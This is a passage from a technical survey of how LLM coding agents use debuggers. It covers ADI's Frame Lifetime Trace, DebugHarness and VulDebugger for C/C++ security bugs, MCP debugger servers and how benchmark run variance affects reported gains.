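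How much of the gain comes from the debugger is less clear, because SWE-Doctor also writes better tests. On the same 50 bugs, the full system solved 56% and a version without the diagnosis stage solved 48%, a difference of four bugs. In all four, SWE-Doctor's own test was faulty and would have failed even on correctly fixed code. An agent that tries to make such a test pass will go wrong, but one that watches the program run can still learn something from it. The evidence SWE-Doctor requires doesn't have to come from pdb, because its debugging agent also has a shell and the output of a probe counts too.

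## ADI: an interface that reports whole function calls

InspectCoder and Debug2Fix keep a debugger's output out of the main agent's conversation, but the agent that does the debugging still learns about the program one pause at a time. The Agent-centric Debugging Interface (ADI) instead returns a record of a whole function call, with the arguments, every line that ran, what each line changed and the result. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes ADI and FramePilot, an agent that uses it. The researchers, from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and Ant Group, presented the work at FSE, a software engineering conference, in July 2026.

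### What a line-level command costs

The argument for ADI starts from how little an agent learns per model call in an ordinary debugger. Sending `next` or `p scores` takes a full model call and returns one line of source code or one value. Xiang and colleagues gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet a pdb session along with its usual tools. The agent tried to debug in 191 tasks and used `next` an average of 10.1 times in each. They read all 191 attempts by hand and found that the agent gave up on debugging in 53% of them.

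In one attempt, the agent exchanged 29 messages with pdb, made no clear progress and went back to writing scripts. With the invented values from the first section, 29 calls at the start of a conversation use 493,000 input tokens. Three calls use 36,000, even if each reply is 2,000 tokens long instead of 500. Longer replies therefore reduce total input tokens if they replace enough calls.

The 53% figure doesn't prove that stepping is the problem, though. An agent with more practice might set its breakpoint closer to the fault and need fewer steps. Agents can also save calls by batching commands, without changing what the debugger returns. pdb accepts several commands on one line, separated by `;;`, and InspectCoder's Inspector sends its actions in batches. But to batch ten `next` commands, an agent has to know that it wants to go ten lines further, and it usually steps through unfamiliar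 code because it doesn't know where to stop.

### The Frame Lifetime Trace

ADI's unit of information is the Frame Lifetime Trace, the record of one function call from entry to exit. Formally, it has five parts:

FLT = (*fid*, *fid*_caller, *args*, *ret*, *τ*)

- *fid* identifies the call by the function's name and a number, so `trimmed_mean#3` is the third call to `trimmed_mean`.
- *fid*_caller identifies the call that made this one.
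- *args* holds the arguments at the start of the call.
- *ret* holds the return value, or the exception if the call failed.
- *τ* lists the statements that ran, in order.

Each entry in *τ* has four parts of its own: the line number, the statement, the set of changes it made to variables, and the identifier of any call it started. For the original `report.py`, the trace of the call to `report` would look roughly like this:

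```
Current focus frame: report.py:report#1
Argument value: scores = [4, 8, 9]
line  6   mean = trimmed_mean(scores)
          New var:  mean = 8.5
          Modified: scores = [8, 9]
          Calls:    trimmed_mean#1
line  7   return f"{len(scores)} judges, mean {mean}"
Return value: '2 judges, mean 8.5'
```

The entry for line 6 alone contains the information that took nine commands to get in the pdb session. ADI compares the variables before and after each statement, so it also reports changes that a function makes in place, which `display scores` in pdb misses.

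### Moving through the calls

ADI models a debugging session as Σ = (*B*, *T*, *i*), where *B* is the set of breakpoints, *T* is the sequence of all calls in one run of the program, and *i* is the position in *T* of the call the agent is looking at. Commands change *B* or *i*, or just return information.

`crash.py`, which calls `report` three times and fails on the third, makes a convenient example. Its sequence is `report#1`, `trimmed_mean#1`, `report#2`, `trimmed_mean#2`, `report#3`, `trimmed_mean#3`.

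| Command | What it does | In `crash.py` |
|---|---|---|
| `break` | Marks a function, with an optional condition | Marking `trimmed_mean` selects three calls; adding `len(scores) == 1` leaves only the third |
| `clear` | Removes a breakpoint | |
| `continue` | Moves to the next marked call | From `report#1` to `trimmed_mean#1` |
| `prev` | Moves to the previous marked call | From `trimmed_mean#3` to `trimmed_mean#2` |
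| `step-into` | Jumps to any call by its identifier | Straight to `trimmed_mean#3` |
| `step-out` | Moves to the caller | From `trimmed_mean#3` to `report#3` |
| `call-tree` | Lists the calls below this one, with arguments and return values | From `report#1`, shows that `trimmed_mean#1` received `[4, 8, 9]` and returned 8.5 |
| `execute` | Runs a statement inside a chosen call, at a chosen line | Prints `sorted(scores)[1:]` at line 2 of `trimmed_mean#1`, giving `[8, 9]` |

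After each movement command, the agent receives the trace of the call it has reached. Going backwards is as easy as going forwards, since both only change *i*, whereas GDB has to log the effect of every instruction before it can go backwards. `step-into` is also more powerful than the usual command of that name, which enters only the call the program is about to make.

`execute` also takes a number, *k*, which selects the *k*-th time the program reaches the line. In a loop that runs fifty times, the agent can print a variable on the thirtieth pass without writing a breakpoint condition. The statement can assign to variables as well as print them, so the agent can try a different value inside the call, much as InspectCoder's Inspector does. This changes neither the source file nor the recorded sequence.

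### Rerunning the program instead of pausing it

Recording every line of every call would make most programs too slow to be practical. ADI therefore runs the program once and records only the sequence of calls. When the agent moves to a call, ADI runs the program again from the beginning, using `sys.settrace` to trace the lines of that one call. `execute` also requires a new run.

This is cheap for the programs in SWE-bench. Tracing the faulty functions raised the average time for the official failing tests from 0.68 to 0.87 seconds. FramePilot reran the program 5.19 times per task on average, which took about four seconds in all, and a single model call can take longer than that. (FramePilot itself debugs a script that it writes from the issue text to reproduce the problem.)

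Rerunning also avoids several difficulties that agents have with pdb. No process has to stay paused while the model thinks, so a timeout or crash can't destroy a live session. Each request to ADI includes the command that starts the program. ADI attaches breakpoints to functions, so adding a comment at the top of a file doesn't move them to the wrong place.

This approach requires every run to make the same calls in the same order. Otherwise, `trimmed_mean#3` in the second run may be a different call from `trimmed_mean#3` in the first, and the agent will combine values that never occurred together. Threads, random numbers, the clock and network replies can all change the calls or their order. So can a loop over a set of strings, because Python by default hashes strings differently in each process, which can change the order of the loop. Each rerun also repeats the script's side effects, so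 a script that adds a row to a database adds another row each time. If a program takes an hour to fail, most commands will take about an hour.

rr avoids the first of these problems by recording everything that could differ between runs. ADI has no such recording. Xiang and colleagues instead tell the agent to write a minimal script that behaves the same way each time, and they report no noticeable trouble from programs that didn't. That is believable for SWE-bench, where most tasks concern libraries that give the same output for the same input. It would be a much bigger problem on a web server.

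ADI limits its output in ways that can hide a bug. For a large loop, the trace shows the first and last passes and collapses the rest into one skipped block, so if the 500th of 1,000 records is malformed, the agent has to suspect it and look there with `execute`. `call-tree` goes only three levels deep, and ADI doesn't trace external libraries. The trace of a single call also shows little of concurrency faults, memory leaks or faults spread over many short calls, and Xiang and colleagues expect ADI to be poorly suited to them.

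### One bug from start to finish

The astropy-12907 task comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Astropy can combine small mathematical models into larger ones with the `&` operator, and the function `separability_matrix` works out which outputs of the combined model depend on which inputs. It returns a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input, where `True` means that the output depends on the input.

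The bug appears with a model such as `Pix2Sky_TAN() & (Linear1D() & Linear1D())`. `Pix2Sky_TAN` turns a pair of pixel coordinates into a position on the sky, so each of its two outputs depends on both inputs. Each `Linear1D` is a straight line with one input and one output, so the lower right corner of the matrix should have `True` only on the diagonal. Instead, all four entries there are `True`, as if each line's output also depended on the other's input. The code doesn't crash, and the result is correct without the brackets.

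Without a debugger, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the wrong matrix, changed the code, ran the script again and got the same matrix, then tried another change. With pdb, it set a breakpoint near the suspicious code and began the session of 29 exchanges described above. Xiang and colleagues then show how the search could go with ADI, in what they present as the ideal session.

The agent starts with `call-tree` from the first call to `_separable`, the function that does the work. The tree includes `_cstack#2`, which joins the matrices of the two halves of the model. Its arguments are correct:

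- `left` is `[[1, 1], [1, 1]]`, for the sky projection.
- `right` is `[[1, 0], [0, 1]]`, for the two straight lines.

Its return value has ones in all four places of the lower right corner. Correct values went in and a wrong one came out, so the fault is in this call or something it calls. The agent sets a breakpoint on `_cstack` with a condition on the shapes of the two arguments, which selects this call, and gets its trace. The important lines are these:

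| Line | What it does | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 244 | Creates `cright`, a matrix of zeros with room for `right` | All zeros |
| 245 | `cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = 1` | Ones in the whole lower half |
| 247 | Joins `cleft` and `cright` and returns the result | The wrong matrix |

Line 245 should copy the values of `right` into the lower half of `cright`, but it writes 1 everywhere. Replacing `1` with `right` fixes the bug, and Astropy's developers made the same change. The brackets matter because Python evaluates `a & b & c` from left to right. Without them, the combined part is always passed as `left`, and the code for that side copies the values correctly.

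In the ideal session, the agent then uses `execute` to print `cleft` and `cright`, but this only confirms what the trace already contained. Two commands were enough to find the bug. A probe that called `_cstack` with these two matrices or a careful comparison of the code for the two sides would also have revealed it, but the agent would have had to identify `_cstack` on its own, whereas the call tree pointed to it.

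In real sessions, FramePilot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet used `call-tree` in only 16 tasks and `execute` in 44. Across all the models, `break` and `continue` were the most common commands, at about two and a half uses each. The models seem to have used ADI largely as a debugger with better output, setting a breakpoint on a suspect function and reading the trace.

In the django-11119 task, FramePilot relied mostly on `execute` to find the bug. Django's template engine has a setting called `autoescape`, which turns characters such as `<` into harmless text, and one method ignored it. FramePilot ran a `print` statement inside the eighth call to `Template.render` and found that the setting was off in the engine but on in the object that held the template's variables. The fix was to pass the engine's value to that object. The rendered page alone would have shown that the setting had no effect, but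 not where in the code the problem occurred.

### Results with and without ADI

The main experiment compared three agents with the same workflow: orient in the code, reproduce the issue, analyse the cause, write the patch. The plain agent had file editing and a shell. The other two had these plus either pdb or, in FramePilot's case, ADI. The plain agent could write execution probes, so it is a much fairer baseline than the `rewrite` agent in debug-gym. Each agent could spend up to $4 on a task. The table shows the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent solved, and the average cost per task where Xiang and colleagues give one.

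| Model | Plain agent | With pdb | With ADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.0% ($1.02) | 55.8% ($1.62) | 63.8% ($1.28) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.4% ($0.49) | 45.0% ($0.89) | 51.2% ($0.58) |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% ($0.87) | 31.2% ($1.09) | 36.2% ($0.93) |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.2% | 28.4% | 31.4% |

With pdb, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 59% more to run and solved four more tasks, or about $75 for each extra task. With ADI, it solved 44 more at about $3 each. pdb made almost no difference for any of the models. Debug2Fix likewise found that an agent gains nothing from having debugger tools in its main tool list.

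Each of these figures comes from a single run, and results vary between runs even at temperature 0, the setting the experimenters used. At that setting a model always chooses the likeliest next token, so in theory its output should be repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setting. The same agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the variation. They attribute this partly to the way servers process many requests at once, which changes the arithmetic very slightly. Two runs typically diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agent then tries a different solution.

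Qwen3-32B, one of the models they ran, scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% in one scaffold at temperature 0. ADI's gains of 2.2 points with Qwen3 and 3.6 points with GPT-4o could therefore easily be luck. The pdb agent's small gains and losses also fall within that 5.4-point spread, but the gain of 8.8 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeds it.

The task-by-task results also suggest that the gain is more than run-to-run variation. FramePilot solved 62 tasks that the plain agent failed. Since it was ahead by 44 overall, the plain agent must have solved 18 that FramePilot failed. Two runs of the same agent also disagree on many tasks, but they would split 80 disagreements roughly evenly. FramePilot also beat the plain agent with every model on both Verified and Lite, although the two sets share some tasks.

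Stronger models gained more from ADI and used it more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used it in 71% of the Verified tasks and Qwen3 in 28%. On the 62 tasks that only FramePilot solved, its sessions were short, with an average of 6.39 commands.

ADI seems to have helped the agent understand bugs as well as find them. Xiang and colleagues measured how often a patch covered the functions and files that the developers had changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ADI raised this rate from 61.6% to 66.4% for functions and from 77.0% to 78.8% for files. The share of solved tasks rose by more than either, so some of the extra repairs must be in functions that the plain agent also found but fixed wrongly.

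FramePilot solved 319 tasks, three more than Anthropic's own agent for the benchmark with the same model, but that difference is meaningless for single runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and a year later the best score on Verified had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI. Nobody has published a test of ADI with a current model. The trend in the table suggests that better models would use ADI well, but they would also have fewer failures for it to prevent and might find the cause of most bugs by reading the code.

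### Which parts of the trace matter

Xiang and colleagues also built the trace up piece by piece, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| What the agent received | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No ADI | 130 | $0.90 |
| Executed statements and their changes | 142 | $1.14 |
| The same, plus arguments | 145 | $1.23 |
| The same, plus the return value | 152 | $1.26 |

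The list of statements brought the largest gain. The other rows differ by three and seven tasks, too few to mean much in one run. Arguments and return values often duplicate what the statements show. For `trimmed_mean`, an agent without the full trace could still work out the original list from the fault on line 2 and the caller, but it would need to do more reasoning.

This experiment left out the commands. Nobody has compared the full ADI with a version that can fetch the trace of a named function but has no breakpoints, call tree or movement between calls. The models seldom used `call-tree`, so the simpler version might do nearly as well.

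### Adding ADI to other agents

Xiang and colleagues added ADI to two existing agents because a tool that helps a simple agent like FramePilot might be redundant in a better one. They gave mini-SWE-agent, which works through shell commands, instructions for ADI and an optional debugging stage. They let AutoCodeRover, which collects relevant code before writing a patch, use ADI while collecting.

| Agent and model | Tasks solved without ADI | With ADI | Cost per task |
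|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 264 | 292 | $1.43 → $1.57 |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 108 | 128 | $0.98 → $1.16 |
| AutoCodeRover, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 231 | 248 | $0.74 → $0.86 |
| AutoCodeRover, GPT-4o | 192 | 204 | $0.65 → $0.72 |

The reported gains of 6.2% to 18.5% are relative to the number of tasks each agent already solved. As a share of all 500 tasks, the gains are 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The agent that originally solved the fewest tasks had the largest relative gain.

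The scores without ADI match those that Xiang and colleagues list for the original agents, most of which they took from the agents' papers and the public leaderboard. Other people may therefore have run the baselines, perhaps with a slightly different version of the agent or the model. All four differences are in the same direction, which is some evidence of an effect, but it is weaker than the evidence from FramePilot. Magnuson and colleagues cite ADI as a case where access to program state helped. In their own single-run pilot, one model did better with pdb than with a shell, but the result reversed when they ran each agent three times.

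### How far the form of a tool matters

An agent with a shell could do everything ADI does by writing its own tracer with `sys.settrace`, as in the pdb section, and printing the lines and variables of any function. ADI therefore mostly makes this information easier to get, and one may ask how much that can do by itself.

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tested this directly, though without a debugger. They gave coding agents six sets of tools that could do roughly the same things:

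- a shell alone
- a shell with separate tools for searching, viewing and editing files
- a shell with a search tool that takes questions in ordinary language
- Python code blocks instead of a shell
- a shell with a tool for recording hypotheses
- a shell with a notepad for free-form thoughts

Three models, Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted 65 recent GitHub issues ten times with each set, for a total of 11,700 runs.

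The agents solved a similar share of issues whichever tools they had, but their costs differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 80 steps on average with the shell and 55 with Python blocks, because one block can search, edit and run a check together. The models often wrote and read back about the same total amount of text with either tool, and the saving came mainly from making fewer calls. The argument that ADI lowers cost is the same, but this test used newer models and ten runs per task.

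By contrast, the separate tools for small file operations made the strong models, Kimi and Claude, use about 20% more input tokens, because they split up work that these models would have combined in one shell command. A pdb session also does only one small operation per call. The weakest model, Qwen3Coder, made far fewer broken edits and malformed commands with the separate tools, and the chance that nine attempts at the same issue would all succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. A model that often gets shell syntax wrong might benefit from simple debugger commands for the same reason.

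The tool for recording hypotheses, which resembles the log that Zeller recommends, made little difference. Most agents ignored it or recorded a single hypothesis, and they rarely kept several explanations open at once. The tool gave the agent no new information, whereas an experiment in a debugger can prove a hypothesis wrong.

If the form of a tool changes cost and consistency but hardly affects the number of issues solved, ADI's 8.8-point gain needs another explanation. The most likely one is that ADI gave agents information they would otherwise have lacked. Agents search and edit files in every run, with or without a special tool, so a more convenient tool for that gives them no new information. They rarely write a tracer, and ADI let them see the values inside a function call with one command. But the models and benchmarks also differ, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had more to gain from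 any help than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A small experiment could separate these explanations by giving the plain agent a short tracing script and a sentence about when to use it, then comparing it with FramePilot over several runs. If the two did equally well, that would suggest that the information matters rather than the interface.

Xu and colleagues also ran a smaller check on tasks whose issue text includes a full stack trace, which they call debugging tasks. Python blocks saved fewer steps on these tasks than on others. They saved Kimi 9 steps per run, compared with 25 on tasks that add a feature. They saved Qwen3Coder 7 steps, compared with 40, and it used more input tokens than with the shell. Debugging possibly leaves less to bundle because the agent often has to read one result before it can decide what to run next. A trace of a whole call helps with this because the agent doesn't need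 to decide in advance which values to print.

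## DebugHarness: agents using GDB on C and C++ programs

Most of the agents described so far repaired Python programs, and Python catches many mistakes at the line where they occur. Reading past the end of a list raises an `IndexError`, and an object stays in memory as long as any variable refers to it. C and C++ offer neither protection. A write past the end of an array usually succeeds and changes whatever is next to it, and a program can free memory that it still has a pointer to. The program then keeps running until something uses the damaged value, possibly much later and in another file. `panel.c`, from the GDB section, is a small example.

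The source code is also less informative, because what an address holds depends on how the compiler arranged the variables and which blocks of memory the program has allocated and freed. The bad pointer in `panel.c`, `0x616b73776f`, appears nowhere in the code because it consists of the last five letters of a judge's name. Print debugging is clumsier too, since each new `printf` means rebuilding the program, and the extra code can change the memory layout enough to alter or hide the crash.

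The report from a sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer shows where the program used a bad pointer or index, but often not how that value became bad.

### How DebugHarness works

*Debugharness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent from Nanjing University that uses a debugger to fill this gap. The agent starts with a project's source code and tests, an input that reproduces the crash, and the sanitizer's report. It reads the type of error from the report and adds matching advice to the model's prompt. For a stack buffer overflow, the advice is to find the write that overflowed, then run the program backwards to see how the index or length became too large. For a use-after-free, where a program uses memory it has already freed, the advice is to look at the heap (the area from which programs allocate memory) and trace the order of events.

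The prompt also requires the model to state a hypothesis and discourages it from editing code before checking that hypothesis in the running program. Debug2Fix's editing rule has a similar aim but locks the editing tools, while DebugHarness relies on instructions.

The agent has four main tools, and DebugHarness connects the model to its debugging tools through MCP:

| Tool | What it gives the agent |
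|---|---|
| clangd, a language server (a program that looks up definitions for code editors) | The source code behind a stack frame or a name |
| GDB | Breakpoints, watchpoints, variables and registers in the running program |
| rr | A recording of the crash that the agent can replay in either direction |
| pwndbg, an add-on for GDB | A readable display of memory and the heap |

With rr, an agent that steps too far can step back instead of restarting the program. Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on a 24-core Intel server, which probably provided the processor counters that rr requires.

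GDB can print thousands of lines of raw memory, so the model can send a Python script along with a debugger command. DebugHarness runs the script on the output in a sandbox and returns only the result, such as the number of damaged heap blocks or the contents of a linked list. This saves tokens, but the model sees only what it wrote the script to extract, as with an execution probe.

Models often write a sensible patch with the wrong line numbers, and standard patching tools then reject it. DebugHarness takes the patch's unchanged and deleted lines, finds where they best match the source file, and applies the change there. It then rebuilds the program and reruns the crash input and the tests. If anything fails, the model gets a summary of the errors and continues.

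### One repair from crash report to patch

CVE-2022-1286 is a bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby interpreter that developers embed in other programs. mruby keeps a cache of recently used methods so that it doesn't have to look them up each time. The repair went roughly like this:

1. **The crash report.** AddressSanitizer reported a heap buffer overflow in `vm.c`, the file that runs Ruby code. This gave the agent a location and a type of error, which suggested that some buffer was too small.
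2. **The source at the crash.** The line calls a function through a structure named `m`, which describes a Ruby method. The agent learned that the line is fine if `m` is valid, so the question became where `m` came from.
3. **The paused program.** The agent stopped just before the call and read `m`. It was an out-of-date entry from the method cache, which ruled out a buffer of the wrong size.
4. **The history of the entry.** The agent used watchpoints to follow the cached entry backwards through the run. This led to `mrb_remove_method` in `class.c`, which deletes a method from its class but left the old entry in the cache.
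5. **The patch.** The fix is one added call after the deletion, `mrb_mc_clear_by_class(mrb, c)`, which clears the cache for that class.

`mrb_remove_method` had returned long before the crash, so it wasn't in the crash report's call stack. PatchAgent, an earlier repair agent that reads code through a language server but has no debugger, failed on this bug for that reason, according to its developers.

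The fourth step is harder than it sounds, because the bug is a missing line and a watchpoint pauses only when a write happens. Going backwards from the crash leads to the code that filled the cache entry, but that code was correct when it ran. The model still had to realise that removing the method should have cleared the entry. This is a "why didn't" question, the kind the Whyline answers from its recording, and here the debugger supplies only part of the answer. Sun and colleagues also only outline the session, without listing the commands, and they chose the example.

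### DebugHarness's results

SEC-bench contains 200 real security bugs from 29 open-source C and C++ projects. The developers' fixes change 17 lines on average. Sun and colleagues allowed each attempt up to 75 rounds and $1.

| Model | Bugs repaired | Average cost per bug | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 189 (94.5%) | $0.17 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 185 (92.5%) | $0.64 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 179 (89.5%) | $0.09 | 18.7 |

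These patches are plausible but not necessarily correct. The benchmark checks a patch by rebuilding the program and rerunning the crash input. The agent also has that input, so it can keep trying until the crash stops, even if the cause remains. Most of ChatDBG's fixes for C and C++ programs left the cause in place. DebugHarness also runs the project's tests, which should exclude patches that break something obvious.

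With DeepSeek-V3.2, VulnResolver repaired 67.5% of bugs, the best result among the competing systems. PatchAgent repaired 57.5%, and the general coding agent SWE-agent repaired 37.5%. Sun and colleagues took these figures from the VulnResolver paper, whose experiment used 80 of the 200 bugs, while DebugHarness attempted all 200. DebugHarness's 22-point lead over VulnResolver is probably too large to come from the choice of bugs alone, but the systems weren't tested under equal conditions.

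The comparison between versions of DebugHarness is better evidence, because all three attempted the same 200 bugs with DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Version | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| Full DebugHarness | 179 (89.5%) |
| GDB only, without rr and pwndbg | 164 (82.0%) |
| No debugger | 154 (77.0%) |

The debugging tools together added 25 repairs, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time, according to a chi-squared test. Plain GDB accounts for only 10 of them. The same test on those 10 gives a statistic of about 1.5, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. So there is good evidence that the whole set of tools helps, but little that GDB helps without rr and pwndbg. The test doesn't account for differences between runs of the same agent, and Sun and colleagues appear to have run each version once.

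Even without a debugger, DebugHarness beat every competing system, including PatchAgent, whose design it builds on. This version scored 19.5 points higher than PatchAgent, and the debugging tools added another 12.5 points. The prompt's advice and the other scaffold changes may therefore have helped more than the debugger did, though DebugHarness and PatchAgent attempted different numbers of bugs.

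Null-pointer bugs account for about half of the difference between the full version and the one without a debugger. The full version repaired 90.8% of these bugs, compared with 70.8% without the debugging features, which would be 59 and 46 of 65 bugs. Tracing a null value to its source is the same problem as "why is x null?" in ChatDBG, and inspecting program state seems to help most with it.

Sun and colleagues put more emphasis on use-after-free bugs, where the repair rate dropped from 86.7% to 70.6%. The evidence for this drop is thin because it involves only a few repairs. For a benchmark of this size, the percentages fit 13 of 15 bugs and 12 of 17, which can't be the same set of bugs.

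The debugger took only 11% of the total repair time, and the versions with and without it needed about the same number of rounds. But it sometimes misled the agent. The version without a debugger repaired five bugs that the version with it did not, mostly because compiler optimisation had made the debugging information inaccurate or removed it.

The experiment did not compare the debugger with print statements. The version without a debugger had only the source code and the reports, so it couldn't add a `printf` to the program and run it, as a C programmer without a debugger would. Debuggers ought to have a larger advantage over print statements in C than in Python, because adding a print statement in C means rebuilding the program and can change its memory layout, but the experiment didn't measure that advantage.

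### VulDebugger: comparing the actual state with the expected state

DebugHarness's model has to work out for itself what a value should have been. An older system, VulDebugger, supplies part of the answer. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Agent That Debugs*, describe how it derives a "crash-free constraint" from each crash, which is a condition that would have prevented it if it had been true at that line. The method comes from an earlier repair tool, ExtractFix. These are four of the constraints:

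| Operation that failed | Condition that should have held |
|---|---|
| Dividing by *b* | *b* ≠ 0 |
| Following a null pointer *p* | *p* ≠ 0 |
| Following a pointer out of bounds | The pointer stays inside its allocated block |
| Arithmetic on *a* and *b* | The result fits the range of its type |

VulDebugger translates the constraint into a sentence, because GPT-4 had misread one of ExtractFix's formulas and concluded that the faulty code was correct. The model can then run the program to a chosen line in LLDB, print values and read source code. Each time it picks a line, it is prompted to consider what the state should be there and compare that with the actual state. This is close to Zeller's prediction and experiment. A second agent with a fresh conversation writes the patch from a summary of the diagnosis.

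In one bug in libtiff, a library for image files, a program crashed when it divided by `horizSubSampling`, which was zero despite a constraint that it be nonzero. The model found no assignment to the variable in the function that crashed, so it moved up to the calling function, where the value was already zero, and then to `main`, which had set it. The fix went into `main`. A check next to the division would also have prevented the crash, but only after the bad value had passed through two functions. This search was easier than the one in mruby because all of the functions involved were still on the call stack.

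Liu and colleagues tested VulDebugger with GPT-4o on 50 bugs from real C projects and counted a repair if one of three attempts succeeded. VulDebugger repaired 30 bugs, 19 with patches equivalent to the developers' fixes and 11 with patches that only stopped the crash. AutoCodeRover, which has no debugger, repaired 14, and GPT-4o alone repaired 8 when given the faulty function and the crash information. Without the constraint, VulDebugger repaired 22, so knowing the expected state added about eight repairs. Liu and colleagues didn't test a version with the constraint but no debugger, so the debugger's own contribution is unknown.

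VulDebugger found both the cause and a suitable place for the fix in 33 of the 50 bugs, but repaired only 25 of those 33. Debug2Fix also had trouble turning a correct diagnosis into a correct patch.

A breakpoint can pause a program on the wrong pass through a line, and in one case this misled the model. It set a breakpoint on an `if` statement, and the program paused the first time it reached that line, but the crash came on a later pass. The values did not seem to fit the error it was investigating, so the model concluded that a pointer was uninitialised. The fault was a comparison written as `>= 4` that should have been `> 4`. An agent that works backwards from the crash, as DebugHarness can with rr, starts from the right pass. Liu and colleagues discuss this bug as a failure, but it is among the 30 repairs because the patch stopped the crash.

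VulDebugger's 60% and DebugHarness's 89.5% come from different bugs and from models more than a year apart, so they don't show which design is better. VulDebugger's approach is also narrower, since it works only for bugs that crash the program and only if the tool can extract a constraint. Liu and colleagues used just 36 bugs from a collection of 5,001 reproducible ones, after excluding C++ projects, older environments, slow builds and bugs without a constraint.

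### Connecting an agent to LLDB, WinDbg or GDB

DebugHarness and VulDebugger are research systems with their own connections to a debugger. Developers can now give an ordinary coding agent similar access through MCP, and the official LLDB and WinDbg projects provide this access.

LLDB's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a built-in MCP server with one tool, `lldb_command`, which takes the number of a debugger session and any command that a user could type. A helper program, `lldb-mcp`, connects clients such as Claude Code and starts LLDB if it isn't already running. The agent can set breakpoints, step and read memory, but it can also change memory, call functions in the program and run shell commands on the computer through LLDB's `platform shell` command. ChatDBG checks its model's commands for this reason, while LLDB's documentation describes no such check. In LLVM's *Document MCP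 support in LLDB* (2025), the feature's developer expected it to change significantly as it matured.

WinDbg, Microsoft's debugger for Windows programs, gained an official MCP server in October 2026. The server connects an agent to a session the developer has open, which can be a live program, a crash dump or a recording made with Time Travel Debugging, Microsoft's counterpart to rr (Rajan, 2026, *Introducing WinDbg MCP*). The agent can run debugger commands, read source code and write scripts. Its actions appear in the WinDbg window, and only one client can connect to a session at a time. The supported clients are VS Code with GitHub Copilot and the Copilot command-line tool.

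The developer sees a security warning and a Secure Mode option before starting the WinDbg server. WinDbg has long had a Secure Mode, which disables the command that opens a shell and restricts extensions, according to Microsoft's *Features of Secure Mode*. If the new option does the same, an agent could still control the program it is debugging but would find it harder to affect the rest of the computer.

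An independent project, mcp-windbg, runs Microsoft's console debuggers without the WinDbg window. It also works with other agents and can process a folder of crash dumps. According to PyPI's *MCP Server for WinDbg Crash Analysis*, it supports kernel debugging, in which the agent controls an entire Windows machine instead of one process. It accepts any debugger command. Crash dumps can contain passwords and personal data, so users can install a filter that removes them before the output reaches the model, according to Claude Marketplaces' *MCP Server for WinDbg Crash Analysis*.

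The MCP servers for GDB in public directories are third-party projects, and they differ in how much they allow:

- Glama's *MCP GDB Server* describes tools for loading programs and core dumps, setting breakpoints, stepping and examining memory, plus one that runs any GDB command.
- Glama's *gdb-mcp* describes a server that can attach to a process that is already running and can send several commands in one call, which avoids paying for a model call per step.
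- ALMC Security's *MCP Server GDB* lists separate tools for fixed operations, such as stepping over a line, listing local variables and reading memory.

Fixed operations are easier to supervise, because a tool that only reads memory can't open a shell. Arbitrary commands are more flexible, but they give the agent shell access through GDB's `shell` command. This adds little risk if the agent already has a shell. Such an agent could also run GDB in batch mode without a server, so the server's main benefit is that it keeps the program paused between calls.

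## Two controlled tests of debugger access

When researchers add a debugger to an agent, they usually change other things at the same time. In *debug-gym*, pdb was also the agent's only general way to run code. Debug2Fix's subagent came with new prompts, a second conversation and, in the best version, a rule about editing. Extra tools and subagents also lead to more model calls, which give the agent more chances to notice a mistake. Most of the comparisons rest on a single run of each agent, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

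Two experiments from late 2026 separate some of these effects. Magnuson and colleagues replaced an agent's shell with pdb and kept nearly everything else the same. Daxerer and colleagues planted faults in short programs and had agents look for them with and without tools.

### How many runs a comparison needs

If an agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the true difference between two agents is δ, the usual estimate of how many runs each agent needs is

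*n* ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level requires two runs of each agent for a five-point gain, nine for a two-point gain, and 36 for a one-point gain. With three runs of each, an experimenter has the same chance of detecting a gap of about 3.4 points.

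Results on a single task depend far more on luck than an average over 500 tasks does. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the results on flights the agents never saw. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Scores typically varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. When two combinations were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

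Those numbers come from one machine-learning task and won't carry over exactly to bug fixing. Still, they're a reason to put little weight on single examples of a bug that an agent fixed with a debugger and missed without one, such as the Faker bug in Debug2Fix.

### Replacing the shell with pdb

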